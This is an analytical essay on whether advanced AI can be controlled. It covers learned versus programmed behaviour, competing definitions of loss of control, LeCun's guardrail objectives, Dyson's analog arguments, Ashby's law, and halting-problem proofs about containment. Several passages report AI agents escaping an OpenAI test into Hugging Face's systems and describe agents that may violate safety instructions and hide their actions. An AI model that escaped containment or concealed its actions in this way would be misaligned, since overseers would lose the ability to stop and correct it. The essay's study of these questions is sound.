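# Programmability and the control of advanced AI: what proofs, experiments and incidents show about digital, learned, analog and emergent systems

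## What programmability and control mean

A machine is programmable if people can decide what it does by writing instructions for it. Controlling an AI system means, roughly, being able to direct it, correct it and stop it. Nearly every AI system in use today runs on a digital computer, which only executes instructions. When payroll software pays someone twice, programmers look for the faulty line and change it. Researchers disagree about how far people can control a large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, in the same way. Part of the disagreement is about facts, and a fair amount comes from words like "program", "control" and "emergent", which each have several meanings.

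### Written instructions and learned weights

Operators of some of the earliest electronic computers set up each new job by moving cables on a plugboard. The stored-program computer instead keeps its instructions in memory. This memory consists of numbered cells, each holding a number, and some of those numbers are codes for instructions, such as adding two cells, copying a cell, or jumping to instruction 40 if the result is zero. The processor reads and carries out one instruction, then goes on to the next. The first electronic machine of this type, the Manchester Baby, ran its first program on 21 June 1948 with a memory of 1,024 bits. Anyone who can write to such a memory can change what the machine does, completely and at once. A *programmable system*, in the strict sense, is a machine whose behaviour follows from explicit instructions that people can write, read and replace.

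The same memory also holds data, and most of what determines a neural network's behavior is in that data.

Suppose a programmer wants a machine to work out the bill for a basket of apples and pears. Apples cost 2 coins each and pears cost 3. If the programmer knows these prices, one line of code can add twice the number of apples to three times the number of pears. If not, a very small neural network can find the prices from old bills. It multiplies the number of apples by one adjustable number and the number of pears by another, then adds the results. The adjustable numbers are its *weights*, or parameters, and both start at zero. The programmer writes only a rule for adjusting them. The rule subtracts the network's answer from the true bill to get the error. For each fruit, it then multiplies a tenth of the error by how many of that fruit were in the basket and adds the result to that fruit's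 weight.

The first old bill is for one apple and one pear, 5 coins. The network's answer is 0, the error is 5, and each weight goes up to 0.5. The next bill is for two apples and one pear, 7 coins. The network now gives 1.5, so the error is 5.5, and the weights move to 1.6 for apples and 1.05 for pears. After a few hundred passes over these two baskets, the weights are very close to the actual prices, 2 and 3, although nobody typed those prices in.

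Now the code stays the same but the bills change, so that every basket holds as many pears as apples. One of each costs 5 coins, and two of each cost 10. Starting from zero, both weights settle at 2.5. The network gets every basket it trained on right, but it prices two apples at 5 coins instead of 4. No line of code is faulty, but the programmer could train the network on the missing case, two apples for 4 coins. The rule would then lower the apple weight to 2.3, but one apple and one pear would come to 4.8, which the network previously got right. More passes over both kinds of basket would fix this. So would setting the weights to 2 and 3 by hand, which is easy here because anyone can see what each weight stands for.

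That last remedy becomes unavailable as systems grow. A *learned system* gets its behaviour from parameters set by training on data, without rules written by hand, and a large model has billions of these parameters. In *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), OpenAI writes, "We design the rules of training, but not the specific behaviors that emerge". The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research produced with guidance from over 100 experts, likewise holds that developers cannot fully predict or control how a model will behave after training.

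Training code can be quite short. In February 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published microgpt, a single file that trains and runs a small GPT-type language model. Julio, in *Demystifying AI*, puts it at about 200 lines of Python that use only three of the language's standard modules. According to *Karpathy's MicroGPT*, its training data is a list of 32,000 names, which it handles letter by letter. A patient reader can follow every line. The trained model has to get right which letters tend to follow which in a name, but no line of the code is a rule about this.

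The training code is a program in the full sense, and the behaviour it leads to is learned. The finished model still runs on a stored-program computer, which multiplies and adds as instructed, and anyone with access can print out the weights. Much of the debate is about whether printing out the weights amounts to reading the program.

### Predicting, understanding, verifying, stopping

Four different abilities go by the name of control, and having one of them is no guarantee of having another.

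Intervening in a system, predicting it and understanding it are different abilities. A rider can usually rein in a horse that shies at a plastic bag, despite being unable to tell when it will shy and knowing very little about its brain. Babylonian astronomers forecast eclipses from long records of earlier ones, but they had no theory of orbits and could not stop an eclipse. A physicist who understands how dice tumble still cannot predict the next throw.

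A *specification* is a statement of what a system must and must not do, precise enough to check behaviour against. *Verification* means proving that the system meets its specification in every case covered, while testing means trying some of the cases. Verification does not require prediction, since an engineer can verify that a lift's doors never open between floors without knowing which floor the next passenger will choose. But the proof is limited to what the specification covers, so if nobody wrote down how the lift should behave in a fire, the proof does not cover fires. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, from the Singapore AI Safety Institute (2026), puts defining a system's purpose under specification and assessing whether the system works as specified under verification, and gives control a separate chapter.

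Some questions a verifier might want to answer are *undecidable*, meaning that no single procedure can answer them correctly, in finite time, for every instance. The best known is whether a given program ever stops, which is called the halting problem. Halting is a *semantic property*, a property of what a program does rather than how its text is written.

Stopping a system is also different from correcting it. Shutting down faulty payroll software stops it, but then nobody gets paid. Correcting it means replacing the bad behaviour and keeping the rest. For written code, that means editing a line. The fruit network needed more training, which also affected a basket that had been fine. Whether the system is to be stopped or corrected, somebody has to notice the problem in time. Control also depends on the system not having learned to evade it.

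### Losing control

Definitions of loss of control vary a good deal between documents. Bengio and colleagues use the phrase for scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control, and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". The glossary of the same work uses "no clear path to regaining control", which is slightly different because a clear path could still be extremely costly. Bengio and colleagues set aside what they call passive loss of control, where people rely on AI so heavily that human control weakens without any system undermining it.

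The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a lower threshold. According to *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), it covers risks from people losing the ability "to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", with no condition that the loss be hard to reverse. The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also sets no such condition in its definition. Its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) describes a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system.

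Whether a loss of control has already happened depends on the definition. In July 2026 AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by taking actions on computers) broke out of a test at OpenAI and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *‘Significant loss of control’* (2026), the Hindustan Times quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who counts this among "significant loss of control events" already under way. That label is reasonable under the panel's definition, but not under that of Bengio and colleagues, because people regained control at a cost well short of extreme.

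All of these share the basic idea that *loss of control* is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Bengio and colleagues worry most about scenarios where regaining control is also impossible or nearly impossible.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) objects that even extensive discussions of losing control seldom establish what control is. It defines control as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. On this definition, control comes in levels and depends on whose control is at issue. A firm may be able to shut off its agent while the firm whose servers the agent has entered cannot. Keeping control of an AI system also does not guarantee keeping control of the things people care about. A town might be able to switch off the AI running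 its waterworks at any moment but have nobody left who can work the pumps, in which case it would control the AI but would have lost control of its water. The programmability debate is mostly about control of the AI system itself, but Chin and colleagues have a point that people want that control for the sake of something else.

### Analog, non-digital and emergent

An *analog system* computes with continuous physical quantities such as voltage or light, while a digital system uses discrete symbols. The fruit bill can also be computed this way. One voltage represents the number of apples and another the number of pears. Each is connected to a resistor, with a conductance of 2 units for apples and 3 for pears. The current through each resistor is the voltage times the conductance, and the currents add up where the two wires join. A meter on the joined wire shows the bill without any instructions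 being run. *Non-digital* is a broader term for any computing system whose working state is not made of discrete symbols, such as analog circuits, optical devices and living neurons.

Being learned and being non-digital are separate properties, though they are easily confused, partly because neural networks take their name from the brain. Today's language models are learned, but they are also digital, because ordinary digital chips simulate the network number by number. A slide rule is analog but not learned, payroll software is digital and not learned, and a circuit whose conductances come from training is both analog and learned. The argument that nobody wrote a model's behaviour is therefore about learning, and it is equally strong on any hardware. The argument that digital methods cannot check continuous physics is about hardware, so on its own it does not apply to a chatbot running in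 a data centre.

*Emergent behaviour* is behaviour of a whole that nobody specified for its parts and that is hard to predict from them. For example, a traffic jam can move backwards along a motorway while every car in it is trying to go forwards. AI researchers often use the term more narrowly. Bengio and colleagues describe emergent capabilities as abilities that appear unexpectedly in a model during training, and that even someone who knew every detail of the training setup would struggle to forecast.

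Behaviour that is hard to predict can still be derivable from a system's parts. For example, traffic jams form in simulations where the drivers have only rules for following the car in front. Philosophers call this weak emergence, meaning that the behaviour follows from the parts and their rules, but in practice someone has to run them to find out what happens. Strong emergence is a much bolder idea, that complete knowledge of the parts and unlimited computing power to simulate them would still leave out something about the whole. Some philosophers think consciousness is strongly emergent, and others doubt that anything is. People who want to control a system with weakly emergent behaviour can run a copy first and watch it, as long as the copy meets the same conditions as the original will. If the system is a digital network, a copy of the program is the simulation. A computer simulation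 would miss any strongly emergent properties, even if those were the ones that mattered for control.

### The two claims

People who believe in control by programming can argue that an AI system is software and its weights are a file. People wrote the code that loads the file, runs it and passes on the results, and they can inspect and change all of that code. They can also copy the file, freeze it, restore last week's version or delete it. A model's output is only text until other software turns it into an email, a payment or a command, and that software can block it. So nobody needs to understand the weights or predict what they will produce. Engineers only need to specify and verify the narrow interface between the model and the world, just as a lift engineer verifies the doors without knowing what the passengers plan to do. On this view, control fails because someone left a gap in the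 interface, and engineers know how to close such gaps. This is close to what the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI calls the default interpretation of the July break-in, that people overlooked basic cybersecurity practices.

The opposing case starts from the fact that people wrote the training procedure, not the behaviour it produced. Nobody can specify in advance what a general-purpose system should do in every situation, so most of its behaviour has no specification to verify against. Closing the gate does not help much either, because a gate narrow enough to verify blocks most of what makes the system useful. A useful agent writes code, talks to people and handles accounts, and a harmful action of that kind can look just like a helpful one. On the panel's graver reading of the same break-in, current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly violate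 safety instructions and hide what they do, and safeguards designed today may not work on agents that can understand them and plan around them. Some extend the case from learning to hardware, as the historian of technology George Dyson does in *The Third Law* (2019), where the trouble with analog machines is that they have no code for a programmer to rewrite.

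## Arguments from the nature of programs and of analog systems

The idea that a machine can do only what people order it to do is about a century older than the electronic computer. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine had "no pretensions" to originate anything and could do whatever people know how to order it to perform. If that is true of machines in general, they look easy to control, because someone must have ordered everything they do.

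### What programmers put in

The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) disagreed in a paper on whether machines can think, writing that machines often surprised him. He blamed the contrary view on a habit of assuming that anyone who knows a fact also knows everything that follows from it. A very short program shows that this assumption is wrong. The program takes a whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats until the result is 1. This takes 10 steps from 26 but 111 steps from 27, climbing as high as 9,232 along the way, which hardly anyone who reads the rule expects.

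Turing also wrote a small program for the Manchester computer that replied to any sixteen-figure number with another number, and he defied anyone to predict its reply to an untried number from its earlier replies. The challenger would have only those replies, while Turing had the program and could rerun, change or delete it. His examples refute the idea that whoever gives a machine its instructions knows what will result, but they don't show that unpredictability reduces the programmer's control.

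Turing proposed writing a program that resembled a child's mind and then teaching it, partly through rewards and punishments. He expected that the teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict the machine's behaviour to some extent. In ordinary computing, by contrast, the aim is to have a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. Turing noted that a learning machine seems paradoxical, because a machine's rules are supposed to describe everything it will ever do and so should not change. He answered that learning changes only more modest rules. In the fruit-bill network, for example, the rule for adjusting the weights stays fixed while the prices change.

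By 1960 people could argue about a working example, a program by the IBM engineer Arthur Samuel that learned checkers. It judged a position by adding up features of the board, each multiplied by a weight, and it adjusted the weights with experience. Samuel reported that after eight or ten hours of machine play, a computer could play better than the person who wrote the program. He gave it the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of features, but didn't specify how much each feature mattered or whether it counted for or against a player.

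Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), discussed these programs in *Science* that May. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) thought they had escaped "the completely effective control" of their makers. But Samuel could switch the machine off mid-game, so losing to it was hardly a loss of control. Wiener's better argument is that people may eventually be able to understand any machine, but a fast machine may finish its task before they do. He imagined a bottle factory that runs for maximum output until the owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable bottles, having learned too late that production should have stopped six months earlier. The owner could have switched the factory off at any time but didn't know when to do it. Wiener compared the situation to locomotor ataxia, in which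 patients with healthy muscles cannot stand up because they cannot feel the position of their bodies. He concluded that if a machine acts too fast and too irrevocably for people to step in, they had better be sure that they have given it the purpose they really want.

Samuel replied in *Science* in September that a machine "is not a genie" and that, apart from occasional malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones that follow from them by the programmer's rules.

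Samuel and Wiener did not really disagree about what the checkers program did. Samuel supplied the aim of winning, as he said, but the weights came from play, and he did not know them beforehand. For his claim to hold, "put in" must cover everything that follows from the rules and the games, whether or not anybody knew it. In that sense the claim is true of every program, but it offers no reassurance. Wiener's bottle factory has no will of its own either. Making each bottle is a subsidiary intention in Samuel's sense, correctly derived from an order to make as many as possible.

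Two decades later, in draft comments on another of Wiener's papers, Samuel (1981) still called Wiener's fears largely unjustified and pointed to the good that computers had done. That record comes from computers that mostly gave their results to a person, who then decided what to do. It is much weaker evidence about the machines that worried Wiener, which act before anyone can react.

### Whether computers can model complex systems

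Some people think machines will stay within bounds for a mathematical reason. The best-known defenders of this view are Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI software company, and the philosopher Barry Smith. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), they argue that AI equal to human intelligence is impossible because computers run algorithms, algorithms implement mathematical models, and nobody can make an adequate model of a complex system such as the human brain. They define a complex system as one that evolves, exchanges energy with its surroundings, behaves differently in different contexts and has no stable set of possible states. They accept that partial models exist, and give a weather forecast as an example in *Why machines do not understand* (2023).

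Landgrebe and Smith's latest statement of the argument, *Why machines will still not rule the world* (October 2026), rests its formal part on *ergodicity*. A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. They borrow an example of a non-ergodic gamble in which each round multiplies a player's money by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal chances. The average multiplier is 1.05, so across all players money grows by 5% a round. But a player who wins once and loses once is left with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of the original sum, a loss of about 5% a round. If everyone starts with 100 coins and plays 100 rounds, the expected holding is about 13,150 coins, while the median player has about half a coin.

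Machine learning relies on averages too. Training reduces the average error on past examples, (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where f(xᵢ) is the model's answer to example i, yᵢ is the right answer and ℓ measures how far apart they are. This average is a fair estimate of future error only if past and future cases come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith hold that people and their surroundings keep producing cases from outside that distribution, so a low error in training and testing does not guarantee a low error afterwards. The fruit network failed in this way after being trained only on baskets with as many pears as apples.

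The gamble itself, though, is easy to model. A program that learns the two multipliers from past records can forecast both the growing average and the typical player's ruin. So a non-ergodic process can follow stable rules that a machine can learn. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the gamble does not generalise to real complex systems, which they say lack its regularity. But then their argument depends on how much regularity there is in language, engineering or human dealings. The theory of ergodicity cannot settle that, so it has to be found out by trying to model them.

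Their critics also argue from physics that the brain is a physical system and that, according to the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, a universal computer could simulate any finite physical system. Landgrebe and Smith answer that the principle is a conjecture, and that in any case nobody could measure the starting state of the roughly 10²⁶ particles in a brain. This is a good reason not to expect anyone to build an AI by copying a brain particle by particle. They add that even an exact simulation would only reproduce one course of events and would not predict an open environment. The simulated brain would then be no better at forecasting than the original, but the original is still intelligent.

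The computer scientist William Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, objects that Landgrebe and Smith's book shows only a practical impossibility with today's mathematics, and that an AI has to do what people do, but not necessarily in the same way. For example, Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof. Human drivers are not that reliable, so Rapaport would compare the number of serious accidents instead. He also notes that Landgrebe and Smith define a complex system almost as one that nobody can predictively model, so their definition already includes much of their conclusion.

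Landgrebe and Smith reject benchmark scores as unreliable evidence that models are becoming more capable. They cite an OpenAI audit of SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix real software faults. The audit found material flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of 138 problems that a strong model had failed to solve consistently. It also found that several developers' models could reproduce some reference solutions from memory. Memorised answers inflate scores, but some of the flawed tests rejected solutions that worked, which makes a model look worse than it is. Neither fault shows that a machine is incapable of the work, and Landgrebe and Smith themselves call language models very effective in software engineering when people review the output carefully.

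People could lose control of the machines they have even if Landgrebe and Smith are right that no machine will match the whole of human intelligence. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 needed skill with computers, not a complete model of a human mind. Wiener had already observed that machines can outpace people at a task without being more intelligent. Landgrebe and Smith offer their argument as reassurance about control, but part of it is a reason to worry. If real use always brings cases unlike the training data, a developer cannot infer from good behaviour in testing that a system will behave well later.

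### Guardrails as objectives

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who now chairs the start-up AMI Labs, has no doubt that machines will eventually surpass humans. He thinks people can still control them by building limits into the machines' objectives.

In *World Models*, slides for an April 2026 lecture at Brown University, LeCun (2026) argues that agents based on language models go straight from a situation to an action and cannot predict the effects first. Brown University (2026) quotes his view that choosing actions this way "might be dangerous". His own design includes a *world model*, which learns from data to predict what would follow from an action. The system searches through possible plans, predicts where each would lead, and scores the predictions against a task objective and guardrail objectives. It looks for the plan with the lowest T(sₙ) + G(s₁) + … + G(sₙ), where s₁ to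 sₙ are the predicted states, T is the distance of the last state from the goal and G is the penalty for breaking a guardrail.

Suppose a household robot fetching a cup of tea can take a 10-second route that passes very close to a toddler or a 20-second route that passes nobody. Each second adds one penalty point, and the robot takes the route with the lower total. If passing close to a person adds 5 points, the short route wins by 15 to 20. If the engineers raise that penalty to 50, the short route totals 60 and the robot takes the long one. The idea is appealing because the engineers can change the robot's behaviour by editing one number whose meaning they know, which is much more like fixing payroll software than retraining a network. Earlier slides from LeCun (2024) describe such systems as controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning".

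However, even a short, clear penalty written by engineers works only as well as the learned world model, because the robot applies the penalty to what the model predicts. If the model misclassifies a crouching toddler as a cushion, the predicted penalty is zero and the robot takes the short route, which scores 10, however high the engineers have set the penalty for people. LeCun's preferred world models also predict in an abstract representation that can leave out irrelevant or unpredictable details, so someone has to make sure that it keeps the details the guardrails need. Someone also has to write the guardrails, and while "too close to a person" is fairly easy to turn into a number, "misleads a customer" is not.

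LeCun does not regard the recent incidents as evidence against his position. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". He blamed leaky, badly designed sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to contain the agents. In Seoul on 12 October, he called an AI takeover science fiction, according to the Korean news report *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026). He also said that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers, a method he had hoped in 2024 to do without.

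If the agents did exactly what they were asked, they were like Wiener's bottle factory, in that their orders left out limits people wanted. That supports LeCun's case for guardrails. It supports his lack of concern only if engineers can write complete limits and build secure sandboxes, which they failed to do in the case of the July break-in.

### Dyson's case for analog systems

George Dyson accepts that programmers control the machines they program, but he thinks machines of another kind are taking over. In *Childhood's End*, Dyson (2019) says that programmers controlled early computers by writing their instructions. Then codes began to replicate themselves, and machines began to supply instructions to other machines. Now, he says, digital computers are joining into networks that work as analog computers, much as engineers once assembled analog vacuum tubes into digital computers. Such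 a network treats a stream of bits as a continuous quantity, so the frequency of signals matters more than their exact sequence. Its complexity lies in its *topology*, the pattern of its connections, so there is no code for programmers to rewrite. In *The Third Law*, Dyson concludes that provably "good" AI is a myth.

Dyson's clearest example is a live traffic map. Drivers report their speed and position in exchange for the map, then use it to choose their routes, which changes the traffic and therefore the map. Dyson says the system has no central model other than the traffic itself, and that no one controls it.

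Suppose a thousand drivers must cross a river by one of two bridges. The map shows the north bridge clear, so they all take it and jam it. The map then shows the south bridge clear, and the next thousand drivers jam that one. The jam keeps moving between the bridges, although no line of code specifies this pattern. Dyson has a point that an army of programmers did not design this behaviour. But the company that runs the map can send half the drivers to each bridge by making a small change to ordinary code. People can sometimes reprogram the cause of an emergent pattern, if they find it.

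His argument from topology to the absence of control has a similar gap. In *AI That Evolves in the Wild* (Dyson, 2019), a discussion published by the online magazine Edge, he says that an analog control system has no program in which "you can change a bit here and get a different outcome". But in the resistor circuit for the fruit bill, anyone can replace the pear resistor with one of conductance 4, and pears then cost 4 coins. Engineers also reset the differential analyser, an analog machine that solved equations with shafts and gears, for each new problem. A brain is hard to reprogram mainly because nobody knows which connections to change. Nobody knows which weights to change in a large digital network either, for most of what it does.

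### Three laws

Dyson also states three laws of artificial intelligence. He gives Ashby's law as the rule that any effective control system must be as complex as the system it controls. The psychiatrist and cybernetician W. Ross Ashby published something narrower in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), under the name *law of requisite variety*. Variety here is a number of distinct possibilities. If D different disturbances can strike, and a regulator has R different responses, then the number of outcomes O that it has to put up with satisfies

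O ≥ D / R,

provided that, under any single response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes.

Suppose the temperature outside a greenhouse can be any whole number of degrees from 9 to 20, which makes 12 disturbances, and the heater has 3 settings, which add 0, 4 or 8 degrees. It is best to add nothing when it is 17 to 20 degrees outside, 4 degrees when it is 13 to 16, and 8 degrees when it is 9 to 12. The greenhouse is then always at 17, 18, 19 or 20 degrees, which is 4 outcomes. No other use of the heater can give fewer, because with 12 outside temperatures and 3 settings, at least one setting has to serve 4 or more outside temperatures, and each of those gives a different temperature inside. Keeping the greenhouse at exactly 20 degrees every time would take 12 settings.

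The greenhouse also contains thousands of leaves, a fungus and several kinds of insect, but the heater needs no settings for them because they don't affect the temperature. The law counts only disturbances that affect the outcome someone wants to regulate. A heater with 12 settings is far simpler than a greenhouse, so "as complex as the system it controls" greatly overstates the law. Dyson's version is closer to a theorem that Roger Conant and Ashby published in 1970, that every good regulator must be a model of its system. But a "model" in that theorem can be just a table that assigns a response to each state of the system, and many states can share a response, as the outside temperatures do.

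How much Ashby's law limits control of an AI depends on what someone wants to regulate. A working off switch stops the machine whatever it was about to do. Because the outcome is always the same, the law's proviso does not hold, and one response can deal with any number of disturbances. Allowing an agent's good payments while blocking bad ones is much harder, because the controller has to distinguish every kind of payment that calls for a different response, and a clever agent can come up with many kinds. Ashby's law is a real obstacle there, but it does not show that such control is impossible or that the controller has to match the agent in every respect.

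Dyson's second law, which he credits to John von Neumann, is that a complex system is its own simplest behavioural description. The idea goes back to von Neumann's lecture *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, given at the Hixon Symposium in Pasadena in 1948 and published in 1951. Von Neumann asked how to define visual resemblance, such as what everything people recognise as a triangle has in common. He suggested that perhaps no definition in words or logic would be simpler than a diagram of the connections in the visual brain. Dyson turned this tentative suggestion about a hard case into the defining characteristic of complex systems.

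Some things have no description shorter than themselves. There are 2ⁿ strings of n binary digits but only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter strings to describe them, so at least one string of every length has no shorter description. Most long records of coin tosses can be shortened very little, if at all, so lacking a short description does not make something intelligent. Controlling something also seldom requires a complete description, as the lift doors showed. If von Neumann's suggestion is right, it rules out a short and complete account of what a brain does, but it does not rule out proving a short statement about a complicated machine.

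The third law, Dyson's own, is that a system simple enough to understand will not be complicated enough to behave intelligently, and a system complicated enough to behave intelligently will be too complicated to understand. The two halves are logically equivalent, so neither supports the other, and Dyson does not derive either from anything else. The best support for the law is that, so far, nobody fully understands a brain or a large language model, while the machines people do fully understand, such as pocket calculators, are not very intelligent.

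Turing distrusted arguments of this type. He wrote that people who have seen thousands of machines, each ugly and built for one narrow purpose, conclude that all machines must be like that. Dyson's argument also depends heavily on what counts as intelligent behaviour. A traditional chess program looks ahead through possible moves and scores the positions it reaches. A student can understand how it works and still lose to it every time. Perhaps this does not count as intelligent behaviour, but then Dyson needs to define what does, and the definition should not include being hard to understand.

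Dyson adds that his law has a loophole, since people can build something without understanding it. Samuel's checkers program and today's language models support this to a degree. The same point is also the best reply to Landgrebe and Smith, who assume that engineers need an adequate model of intelligence before they can produce it, even though evolution produced brains without any model.

But Dyson then infers a lack of proof from the lack of understanding, which does not follow. Suppose a programmer adds a last line to the fruit network's code that replaces any bill above 100 coins with 100. The printed bill then never exceeds 100, whatever the weights are and whether or not anyone understands them. Nobody can prove that the bills are good until someone defines a good bill. That is a serious difficulty for a general-purpose AI, and understanding the machine perfectly would not reduce it.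 Dyson does not use the separate argument from the theorems that no procedure can check every program.

He prefers faith to proof. In Edge's *Analog...The Revolution That Dares Not Speak Its Name*, he writes that real artificial intelligence "will be intelligent enough to not reveal itself". If so, a network that shows no sign of intelligence is as good a candidate as one that does, and it is hard to think of an observation that would count against his claim.

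### The line between analog and digital

Dyson admits in *The Third Law* that there is no precise distinction between analog and digital computing. Later that year, in the discussion on Edge, the computer designer Daniel Hillis wondered whether Dyson was making too much of the distinction, and Dyson replied that he was "definitely making too much of it."

Hillis objected that digital and analog circuits use different engineering tricks to handle noise but do not differ fundamentally in what they can compute. Every physical signal has some noise. Digital circuits deal with it by allowing only certain voltages and rounding everything else to the nearest one, while analog circuits filter out some frequencies. Dyson had compared continuous systems to a line, which still has infinitely many points when cut in half. Hillis replied that cutting an analog signal in half doubles the noise relative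 to the signal.

A continuously varying voltage in a noisy channel delivers only a finite number of bits a second, and a digital channel could deliver as many. The physicist Seth Lloyd pointed out that Claude Shannon had settled this in the 1940s. Shannon's formula for the most information that a noisy channel can carry, in bits a second, is C = B log₂(1 + S/N), where B is the range of frequencies in hertz, S is the power of the signal and N is the power of the noise. A wire with a range of 1,000 hertz and a signal with 15 times the power of the noise carries at most 1,000 × log₂ 16 = 4,000 bits a second.

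Hillis also distinguished several meanings of "analog". A machine may use continuous quantities, its structure may resemble what it computes about, as a map resembles a landscape, or its procedure may be part of its structure, with no separately stored algorithm. Dyson's conclusion that programmers lose control depends on the missing algorithm, not on continuous quantities. His warning is therefore the familiar one about systems whose behaviour nobody wrote down. His own examples, the traffic map and the search engine, run on digital computers, and he allows that analog machines may be higher-level processes on digital components.

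Continuous hardware makes some practical difference to control. In 1950, Turing replied to the argument that a digital machine cannot mimic a nervous system because a small error in the size of one impulse may make a large difference to the next. He agreed that a digital computer could not predict exactly what a differential analyser would print for the value of π, but said it could give the right sort of answer by picking 3.14 with probability 0.55, 3.13 with probability 0.15 and so on. A simulation like this could show how often an analog system is likely to misbehave, but not whether it will misbehave the next time someone switches it on.

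## Proofs that no procedure can check every program

A digital program doesn't have the noise problem, because it does the same thing every time it starts from the same state with the same input. Still, no procedure can answer some questions about digital programs correctly for every program. Turing found the first such question in 1936, and people now cite his result, and others built on it, as proof that nobody can control an advanced AI.

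### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run for ever. A program that counts down from 10 to 0 finishes, but one that counts up from 0 in search of a negative number never does. Anyone can tell this by reading the two programs. Suppose someone claims to have a program, Halts, that can tell whether any program finishes. Given the text of any program P and any input x, Halts always finishes, and prints "yes" if P would finish on x and "no" if P would run for ever.

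A programmer could then use Halts to write another program, Contrary, which takes the text of a program P as input. Contrary first uses Halts to find out whether P would finish if given its own text as input. (A program that counts words, for example, can count the words in its own text.) If Halts prints "yes", Contrary goes into an endless loop. If Halts prints "no", Contrary stops.

Now the programmer runs Contrary on its own text. If Halts prints "yes", meaning that Contrary will finish, Contrary loops forever. If Halts prints "no", Contrary stops at once. Halts is wrong either way, so no program can do what Halts was supposed to do.

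For any procedure proposed as Halts, the proof constructs a program that the procedure gets wrong. A different checker may get that program right, so the proof doesn't produce a program that nobody can ever show to halt or to run forever.

If a program halts, running it for long enough will confirm that. No equally general method can confirm that a program never halts. If one existed, someone could run it alongside the program, and one of the two would eventually finish, which would solve the halting problem.

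### Rice's theorem

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice showed that the limit on deciding halting also applies to any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. No procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has such a property.

Printing 7 on every input is a property of this type. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program has this property. To find out whether some program P halts on input x, a programmer would write a new program that ignores its input, runs P on x, discards the result and prints 7. The new program prints 7 on every input if P halts on x, and prints nothing if it doesn't. The checker would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

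Rice's theorem covers only semantic properties. A procedure can easily decide whether a program's text is longer than 100 lines or contains the word "delete". In a language where "delete" is the only instruction that removes files, a program without it cannot remove any. But a checker that relies on this will also reject harmless programs that contain the instruction but never execute it.

The theorem applies only to the output that a program computes from each input, but people who worry about an AI agent also care about what it does along the way. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) addresses this by treating the whole history of an agent's interaction with its task as the output.

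### From halting to harm

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies the halting problem to a superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than any human. It describes the AI as a program R whose input D is the state of the world. To contain R, people would want two functions. Harm(R, D) returns true if running R on D would harm humans, and false otherwise. Control(R, D) calls Harm, then blocks R if the result is true and lets it run if false.

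They then define a program called HaltHarm, which takes any program T and input I and runs T on I in isolation, so that this step can't hurt anyone. If T finishes, HaltHarm calls HarmHumans(), a routine that harms people. HaltHarm therefore harms people exactly when T halts on I. If Harm gave the right answer about HaltHarm for every T and I, it would solve the halting problem. So no version of Harm is right about every program and input.

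This proved result is about all programs, whereas people would want to contain one particular machine. To apply it to a single machine, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence must be able to simulate a universal Turing machine (a machine that can run any program when given its text) and that the state of the world can include any input to such a machine. They also assume that the superintelligence has a HarmHumans() operation. From these assumptions they conclude that containment is incomputable.

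A machine is containable, in the paper's sense, if some strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm and allows it to act otherwise. A version of Control that blocks everything takes one line of code and prevents all harm, but it fails this definition because it also blocks harmless actions. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge this option and mention sealing the machine in a Faraday cage (an enclosure that blocks radio signals), which would sacrifice its benefits. The theorem rules out only a filter that never allows harmful actions and never blocks harmless ones, which is less than the paper's title suggests. The paper also states Rice's theorem too broadly, as covering any property that some programs have and others lack. That would include having more than ten lines, which can be checked by counting.

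### The Cambridge reply

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge answered within weeks with *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), which accepts the theorem but objects to the conclusion. CSER argues that engineers need to check only the particular programs they want to run, not arbitrary ones. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes is entirely predictable. Similarly, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. CSER also points out that researchers have proved an operating system correct.

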